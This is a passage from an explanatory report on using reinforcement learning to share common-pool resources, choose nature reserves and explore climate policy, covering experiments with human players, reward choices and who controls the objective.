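| C | 25 | 25 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| D | 0 | 50 | 35 | 17.5 | 0 |

Under the equal rule, D has earned the most and loses nothing relative to the others. Each unit returned adds 1.4 to the pool, but the player who returned it gets back only a quarter of that, 0.35. The proportional rule removes this incentive to keep units, but D now has nothing to return, so D's share stays at zero for the rest of the game, even if keeping the 50 was a mistake.

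### Training on imitations of people

RL needs far more games than people would agree to play, so Koster and colleagues built virtual players. They recorded 537 games in which groups of four people played under random, hand-written and early learned planners. They then trained neural networks to predict what fraction of an offer a person would return, based on the four current offers, each player's last return and the size of the pool. The networks had memory, so their predictions could depend on earlier rounds.

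The planner trained only against these virtual players, and its reward was the total they kept over 40 rounds. It observed the pool and the previous round's offers and returns, and had a memory. The design of its network guaranteed equal offers in the first round and prevented it from favouring a player because of their position in the list.

In the first experiment, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, 40 under each rule. They did not know how many rounds there would be.

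| Planner | Pool survived 40 rounds | All four players still active | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| RL | 65% | 55% | Just over 0.2 |

(Read literally, the paper says that all four players were active in 55% of the RL games that survived. That would be 14.3 games, so the figure probably refers to all 40.)

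Koster and colleagues report that players under the RL planner earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules because the pool usually collapsed and everyone earned little. Under the proportional rule, the pool often survived only because one remaining player maintained it.

### A simpler version of the learned rule

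The RL planner divided the pool roughly equally when it was large, and gave more to players who had returned more when it was small. Players who returned little typically received nothing for one to five rounds and then a more generous offer. Koster and colleagues think these offers encouraged players to return more, based on the finding that offers were most closely related to returns in the same round. This is weak evidence, since players can't return more than they have just received.

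They then wrote a formula that imitates this behaviour. It uses the same mixture of equal and proportional shares, but w changes with the pool:

w = (pool/200)²²

The researchers chose the exponent that gave the virtual players the highest total. When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. When the pool is at 190, w is 0.32. At 140, w is 0.0004, so the division is almost exactly proportional.

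In the worked example, D would get almost nothing from the pool of 140. If everyone who receives an offer returns 80% of it, the pool grows to 157, 176 and 197 over the next three rounds. D's offers in those rounds are about 0.2, 2.5 and 35, so D is effectively excluded for two rounds and fully back by the fifth round of the game. Koster and colleagues found that the pool has to grow quite large before sharing becomes more equal, because otherwise players coming back from exclusion receive too little to contribute usefully.

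In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, this formula and the RL planner produced similar totals, and both did better than the proportional rule, but the formula led to less inequality than the RL planner. The researchers then trained new virtual players on 990 games and used these players to train a second planner. With 80 groups per rule, the second planner earned players more than the formula did, but again with more inequality.

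Players clearly preferred the formula to the RL planner. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. But the comparison was uneven, because the instructions explained how the formula worked but told players only that the RL planner aimed to earn everyone as much as possible. This could explain part of the gap in ratings. It also reflects a limitation of the RL planner, since nobody could have written an equally short and accurate description of its neural network.

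### Overlapping pools

Most users of a real resource do not share one pool equally. A farmer may draw on two wells while a neighbour draws on ten. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 individuals in a network, each at the centre of a pool shared with their direct neighbours. Cooperators contribute to these pools, but anyone with too few resources cannot cooperate. Everyone occasionally copies a neighbour, usually one who is doing better.

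Equal sharing again led to collapse. Proportional sharing kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected individuals, an RL planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% and kept the Gini coefficient at about 0.3.

The planner had help finding its policy, however. In eight training runs without help, cooperation averaged about 5%. Seven of eight runs succeeded when the planner began by imitating a set of simple rules that included Koster and colleagues' formula, but none succeeded when the researchers left that formula out. Oin and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's reward, the average amount of resources, does not guarantee equality.

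They also distilled the planner's policy into a simpler rule with weights that depend on local wealth and on how many neighbours the individual at the centre of a pool has. The rule sometimes reserves part of the pool for that individual if they have few neighbours. It mostly rewards contributions around individuals with a moderate number of neighbours, and shares more equally around the best-connected when resources are plentiful. In 20,000-step tests on new networks, compared with 200 steps in training, the RL planner became unstable on two of the four network types, while the simpler rule maintained high cooperation on all four. This is useful evidence for distilling a policy before using it. It is weaker evidence about how people would behave, because the simulated individuals followed a fixed copying formula and the study collected no human data.

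### When people learn the rule

A planner trained on virtual players that imitate recorded behavior can fail if real people start to behave differently. Koster and colleagues report two results that ease this concern. Their virtual players accurately predicted how people would respond to the formula before anyone had played under it. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups each played three games in a row, half the groups under the second RL planner and half under the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the RL planner and fell under the proportional rule, so the planner worked better once players had a little experience with it.

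The comparison may overstate the planner's advantage, because players read in the proportional rule's instructions that anyone who took more than 29% might earn more than the others. The planner's formula also has a loophole that players may not have had time to find in three games. Suppose the pool is full and three players each return 40 of their 50 units. The fourth needs to return only about 23 to refill the pool, since (120 + 23) × 1.4 is about 200. That player keeps 27 units every round while the others keep 10 each, and the formula continues to offer everyone equal shares because the pool is full. The loophole is easier to find with the written explanation that a large pool brings offers for all. The other three would see the totals on their screens and might start returning less, which would shrink the pool.

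Other experiments suggest that people's first reaction to a rule poorly predicts their later behaviour. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave participants a default amount to take from a shared resource. A low default reduced extraction and a high one increased it, but both effects faded, and the reduction faded faster.

Regular retraining would let a planner follow such changes, but it also gives people a reason to manipulate the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that participants may act strategically to influence what a mechanism learns, as well as how it treats them now. Irrigators who knew that this year's records would train next year's planner could return little whenever the planner offered them little, which would teach it that only generous offers work. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism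 Design Policy Learning* (2025) proposes a planner that infers people's hidden traits from their behaviour. This could help it adapt, but its decisions would then depend on guesses about people that they might never see.

### What a large total can hide

The free rider in the last example does not reduce the group's total. The four players together keep about 57 units per round, the most a full pool can provide indefinitely, and they would keep the same total if each kept 14.3 units. Rewarding an RL planner only for the total therefore does not favor the equal division.

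The supplement to the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) shows that, unlike the formula, the RL planners sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. Excluding them temporarily may have increased the group's earnings, but these players would have had good reason to feel cheated. The average Gini coefficient does not reveal this because it is based on how much players end up with, regardless of whether they deserved a penalty.

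Designers can include equality in the reward. When Koster and colleagues did this in simulations, greater weight on equality reduced both inequality and total earnings. Even then, the planner could exclude a cooperative player for a few rounds and compensate them later. Designers could address this problem more directly with a constraint, separate from the reward, that bans penalties for anyone who returns at least the sustainable 71%.

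### Exclusion without an appeal

The participants had agreed to take part, the session lasted at most about 35 minutes, and they earned around £15 an hour on average. Five rounds without an offer was a minor annoyance for them, but a fishing crew excluded for five seasons could lose its boat and may have no other fishery to move to.

A planner can also punish someone by mistake. Players had 90 seconds to respond, and the first time they missed the deadline, the program recorded whatever value their slider showed. A slider left near zero would have looked like selfishness. People may also return too little because they misunderstand the situation. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) found that most participants struggled to learn to act sustainably, even with partners who were willing to cooperate.

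Measurements of the pool can also be wrong. In a test with virtual players, Koster and colleagues gave the RL planner a pool size 90% below the true value, and it divided the pool almost as unequally as the proportional rule does. A faulty fish survey could cause a planner to cut people off even though the stock is healthy.

An appeal would need a person with the authority to reverse an exclusion, and a reason for the exclusion that this person can check. The formula provides such a reason, for example "the pool was at 140 and you returned nothing". A guaranteed minimum offer would limit the harm while the appeal was pending, but it would slow the recovery. In the worked example, if D were offered 10 and kept it, the next round's growth would fall from 12% to 4%.

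Users can also govern a resource themselves. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources* describes online experiments in which users with shared goals organised themselves and sustained the resource. Koster and colleagues deliberately left out communication, voting and agreements between players, so their results show that a planner can help people without these, but not that it would do better than people who can meet and make their own rules.

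Koster and colleagues warn that their participants came only from the UK and the USA and that the same principles may not work in more complex settings. They suggest starting where experiments are safe, such as queues in an amusement park, and see the explainable formula as a way of "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers". A fishing community, for example, could test the formula in simulation, change the penalties and then vote on whether to adopt it.

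## Protected areas and climate policy: who chooses the objective

Researchers have also proposed RL for decisions that affect whole countries, such as where to create nature reserves and when to tax carbon. Many of the people affected would never see the reward, unlike a fishing community that can read the sharing formula it votes on. This report has so far defined reward misspecification as a mismatch between a reward and what its designers want. That definition is too narrow for public policy, because people outside the design team may want something else.

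### Choosing reserves in a simulated landscape

*Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes CAPTAIN, the program used in the New Zealand marine study mentioned earlier. CAPTAIN trains on simulated landscapes divided into cells, each containing individuals of many species that reproduce, spread and die. Human activities such as logging and trawling, called disturbance in the model, kill more individuals of sensitive species and reduce the number of individuals a cell can support. Climate change also kills individuals that cannot tolerate it.

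At each time step, the agent can protect one block of 5 × 5 cells if the remaining budget covers the cost. Protection cuts disturbance in the block to a low level and prevents later increases, but it does not stop climate change. A small neural network scores every block using measurements such as its cost, how many rare species it has and how many of its species no reserve protects yet. The reward is the total value of the species that survive, and in the standard version every species has the same value.

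The researchers decided in advance how often the agent received new survey data and how detailed the data was. They also trained agents on two other rewards. The table gives averages over 250 simulations.

| Survey data | Reward | Species lost, compared with random reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Full counts at every step | Surviving species | −26% |
| Presence or absence at every step, with errors | Surviving species | −24.9% |
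| Full counts at the first step only | Surviving species | −20% |
| Full counts at every step | Commercial value of surviving species | −10.9% |
| Full counts at every step | Protected area | +13.6% |

Repeated surveys with the kind of errors that volunteers make were almost as useful as full counts, which is encouraging for countries with little money for monitoring. The choice of reward mattered much more. When rewarded for area, the agent protected 27.6% more cells than random selection did by buying the cheapest ones, but it lost more species. Species losses under the last two rewards varied so much that they did not differ significantly from those of random reserves. In the terms used earlier, rewarding area is an ontological error if the aim is to prevent extinctions. Silvestro and colleagues point out that total protected area has been central to international conservation targets,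 so a government could easily choose this reward.

In simulations, CAPTAIN usually protected species better than Marxan, the most widely used planning program, which normally looks for the cheapest set of areas that meets fixed targets. With the same budget and all reserves chosen at once, CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64% of the simulations, and its average losses were 9.2% lower. When both programs added one reserve per step and CAPTAIN received full counts each time, these figures rose to 77.2% and 18.5%. But CAPTAIN had been trained to minimize species loss on landscapes from the same simulator, so some advantage was to be expected.

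A test on 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar is better evidence, because both programs had the same target of protecting at least 10% of every species' range. The budget allowed them to protect at most 10% of the island's 22,394 land units. The researchers made 50 versions of the data, with different random guesses about which trees human activity had already removed. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of the versions, and Marxan in at most 2%. The test measured how much of each range the reserves would cover, not whether the trees would survive there. The researchers also set the cost of protecting each unit in proportion to human disturbance, so the calculation accounted for the people living there only as a threat to trees and a factor in the cost of protection.

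### Two rewards for the world economy

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained agents to manage very simple models of the climate and economy. They wanted to find possible policy paths, not to let an agent govern. The state in their first model consists of the excess carbon in the atmosphere, world economic output and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy.

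The agent has two levers, and it can use either, both or neither. One supports renewable energy through a carbon tax, subsidies or both. The other, called degrowth, halves the basic rate of economic growth from 3% to 1.5% a year. The agent should keep excess carbon below 345 billion tons and output above $40 trillion a year. Climate damage reduces growth, so that

yearly growth of output = basic rate − 0.0000857 × excess carbon in billions of tons

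At the carbon limit, damage of 2.96% a year cancels almost all of the basic growth. With degrowth switched on, output shrinks whenever excess carbon is above 175 billion tons. This helps explain why timing mattered so much. The agent needed both levers at first, but had to switch degrowth off before output fell to its lower limit. The agent found paths within both limits that an earlier analysis of the same model had ruled out.

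Strnad and colleagues tried two rewards. The survival reward is 1 for each step within both limits and 0 otherwise, while the distance reward increases as the world moves further from the limits. With the distance reward, trained agents always headed for a future with no excess carbon and endless growth. With the survival reward, some did the same, but others let renewable energy die out and kept a fossil-fuel economy just inside the limits. That economy needs constant intervention, and the earlier analysis had shown that it cannot return to the region where management can safely stop.

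The agents that chose fossil fuels had not failed, because every path that stays within the limits forever earns the same total reward, however close to the limits it runs. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.96, that total is 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. Anyone who prefers the cleaner future has to put that preference into the reward. The distance reward does so, but it also treats more output as always better, which many environmentalists would dispute.

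A second model has seven variables, including population and carbon stored on land, and adds nature protection as a policy option. In a successful path, the agent protected nature throughout and subsidised renewables most of the time. It delayed the carbon tax because an early one would have pushed average consumption below a floor of $7,850 per person. Because the floor applies to the average, an early tax would count as a failure even if its revenue went to the poorest people. The advice to delay the tax therefore depends on how the model measures poverty, which a minister would not know from the recommendation alone.

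### The power to define the problem

Chapman and colleagues argue that whoever writes such a model gains political power. Three of the four authors had themselves worked on the fishery agent that learned constant escapement. They distinguish three kinds of power, following the political theorist Steven Lukes. The examples in the table come from the climate models above.

| Kind of power | How a designer exercises it | Example |
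|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Choosing a reward that favours some interests over others | Rewarding survival instead of distance |
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which kinds of reward and environment to consider | Considering only global limits |
| World-making | Defining states, actions and transitions that others come to accept as reality | Treating all countries as one economy |

Their summary of Strnad and colleagues' study mentions only the distance reward. Comparing the study's two rewards would have supported their argument better, because the same model and policy levers led to opposite energy systems depending on the reward.

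In the fishery example, the state might be the stock of one species, or it might also include the rest of the ecosystem and the people who depend on it. The action might be setting a yearly quota or temporarily closing some areas. An agent that can only set quotas cannot propose closing a spawning ground, even if that would work well. If a government follows the agent for decades, these design choices help determine what lives in the sea and who can make a living from it.

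The climate example concerns private companies. A climate projection can be useful without a list of policies, but an RL agent needs a list to choose from before it can start. A company that supplies the software therefore has a financial interest in which taxes and subsidies are on the list. Elected officials might still make the final decision, but only among options the company had defined. This could happen, but Chapman and colleagues describe no RL project in which a company has done it.

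### Two sites and three rewards

Suppose a government can afford to protect only one of two coastal sites, and protecting a site would end fishing there. Site A is next to a poor village with many fishers. A few prosperous families fish at Site B. The table uses invented numbers to compare the sites under three rewards.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Species saved | 12 | 9 |
| Households that lose their fishing | 200 | 20 |
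| Total income lost per year | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Score if livelihoods do not count | **12** | 9 |
| Score minus 2 per 100 households | 8 | **8.6** |
| Score minus 1 per $100,000 of income | **10** | 6 |

The agent closes the poor village's fishing ground if the reward omits livelihoods, but protects Site B instead if the reward subtracts 2 points for every 100 households. The ranking reverses at a penalty of about 1.7 points, and omitting livelihoods is the same as setting the penalty to zero.

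Counting livelihoods in money selects Site A again, because the village's 200 households earn less in total than the 20 families at Site B. The last two rewards both "include livelihoods", but a summary that said only this would leave out how they are counted, which is the judgement that matters most to the village. A government could also add a constraint, such as barring any reserve that takes fishing from more than 50 households, which would rule out Site A under any of the rewards.

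A later version of CAPTAIN shows how much it can matter to leave an objective out of the reward entirely. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, trained agents to choose land for restoration, with a reward that combined carbon, biodiversity and cost. When biodiversity had no weight, 30% of species became less threatened, compared with 71% to 76% at weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 reduced the carbon gain from 24% to about 11%, but most of the benefit to species was already present at 0.1. The same might not be true for livelihoods, since this reward had no separate term for them.

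The same simulations excluded the most expensive 5% of cells from restoration, partly to represent inhabited places that a project could not move. This simplification is reasonable for an experiment, but in a real plan, whoever chose that percentage while preparing the data would help decide which communities the agent could propose to displace.

### Older models and human committees

Planners made such choices long before RL. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Aquatic Biodiversity Research*, the results of tools such as Marxan depend on subjective inputs, including targets and assumptions about costs. *Integrating regional conservation priorities for multiple objectives into national policy* explains that Marxan can treat lost fishing profits as a cost, which is similar to the third reward in the example. *Incorporation of human–wildlife interactions in ecosystem‐based management*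 used Marxan to plan reserves for endangered guitarfish. Two of the scenarios considered only the animals' habitat, and two also included a goal of covering half the areas people use for recreation.

Chapman and colleagues accept that these problems are not necessarily specific to RL. A written reward can also be easier to criticise than a committee's unwritten reasons, which complicates their argument. Readers can see that the distance reward favours economic growth, and the researchers could rerun CAPTAIN with a different reward and count the extra extinctions, but a decision made in a closed meeting can't be tested this way. Strnad and colleagues suggest that keeping the world within stated limits is easier to justify than maximising the welfare functions that climate economists usually use.

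RL does add some difficulties of its own. Chapman and colleagues emphasise that a trained policy is harder to question than a simpler model, though how much harder depends on the policy. The network in the restoration study has only about 60 adjustable numbers, so an auditor could read them all. The auditor still could not use them to give a village a clear reason for losing its land, because each score combines 16 measurements, some of which depend on the areas already chosen. Simple rules would be easier to explain, but they performed substantially worse in Silvestro and colleagues' simulations.

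Other value judgements are probably hidden among technical settings. One is the discount factor, as with fishing quotas. Strnad and colleagues tuned it to help the agent learn, but at 0.96, breaking a limit 100 steps from now counts for less than 2% as much as breaking it today. When to stop training can matter too. In the seven-variable model, the agent's success rate rose and then fell with further training, possibly because its memory no longer held enough examples from the important early years. These choices are recorded in the published settings, but a reader looking for the study's value judgements would probably look at the reward.

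Finally, an agent that acts every year changes the data it uses for later decisions. Suppose the government closes Site A to fishing and retrains the agent five years later on recent catch records. The records show no fishing income from the site, so reopening it appears to be worth nothing to the village. A single plan from Marxan can cause the same harm, but a person has to decide to run Marxan again and may remember why the catches stopped.

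### Who answers for the result

Chapman and colleagues expect RL to make it harder to hold anyone responsible for environmental damage. In a negligence case, the injured party has to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. A developer could reply that the RL policy had changed as it interacted with its environment, so nobody could have predicted what it would do. If courts accepted this defense, developers would have less reason to protect anyone's interests but their own.

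This defence seems strongest for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, like the cooling controller that retrained every day. It is weaker for a policy that learns in a simulator and then stays fixed, because its developer can test it before deployment. For example, a plot of the fishery agent's policy revealed that it recommended heavy fishing of nearly extinct stocks. A developer who sold such an agent without checking its policy could hardly call the collapse unforeseeable. Chapman and colleagues cite no court ruling on either kind of agent.

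Responsibility could also be unclear when several organisations share the work. A ministry might set the budget, a contractor write the reward function, a university supply the species maps and an official approve the final plan. If the reward function omitted the village, each could say that including it was someone else's job. As with automated exclusion from a shared fishery, the people affected need a named official who can reverse the decision.

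### Asking people what to reward

Chapman and colleagues propose three safeguards. Designers should consult the people who depend on a resource, through interviews, surveys and shared mapping, and let them audit the algorithm. The software and data should be open, with a record of how the designers tuned and trained the agent, because few outsiders could afford to repeat the training. Lawyers should work out how RL fits into existing environmental law.

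CAPTAIN partly meets the second condition, since its developers have published the software and the scripts for the 2022 experiments. They also admit that it still has no effective way to account for local knowledge and needs. The preprint *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2025) proposes to fix this by adding human feedback to the reward. It has not been peer reviewed, and three of its authors list an affiliation with a company, Captain Technologies.

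In the proposal, CAPTAIN first suggests a plan based on species and costs. Local people then compare alternative maps, mark places such as hunting grounds and sacred sites, or explain their views in words. CAPTAIN converts these responses into a second reward, and a factor α sets the weight of this reward relative to the biological one. The agent trains again, and the cycle repeats until people find a plan acceptable.

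Groups within a community rarely agree, so the program also needs a way to combine their views. Suppose one plan scores 9 out of 10 for farmers' satisfaction and 2 for fishers', while another scores 5 for both. The first has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. The preprint recommends a max-min rule, which chooses the plan with the highest score for its least satisfied group, in this case the second. According to the preprint, this should stop a large or vocal group from sacrificing a small one.

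The max-min rule protects only the groups on a list, so whoever draws up the list decides which groups are protected. The rule also gives each group a reason to exaggerate its dissatisfaction, because the lowest score determines the outcome. Whoever sets α decides how much the groups' feedback counts, and at α = 0 it has no effect on the plan.

The preprint reports no trial with a real community. It proposes testing the software with language models playing local residents, but only to find technical faults, and it warns against substituting them for people. The closest evidence from actual use is the resource-sharing game in the previous section. Its players preferred a formula they could read to an RL planner with no comparable explanation, but they could not help write the reward.

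Documentation would be easier to try first. For the two coastal sites, a public record should include the reward formula, the interests it leaves out, the actions the agent could not take, and the plans that other reasonable rewards would have produced. Villagers at Site A could then see that they would lose their fishing ground because the government counted income instead of households, and could challenge that choice before the closure began.
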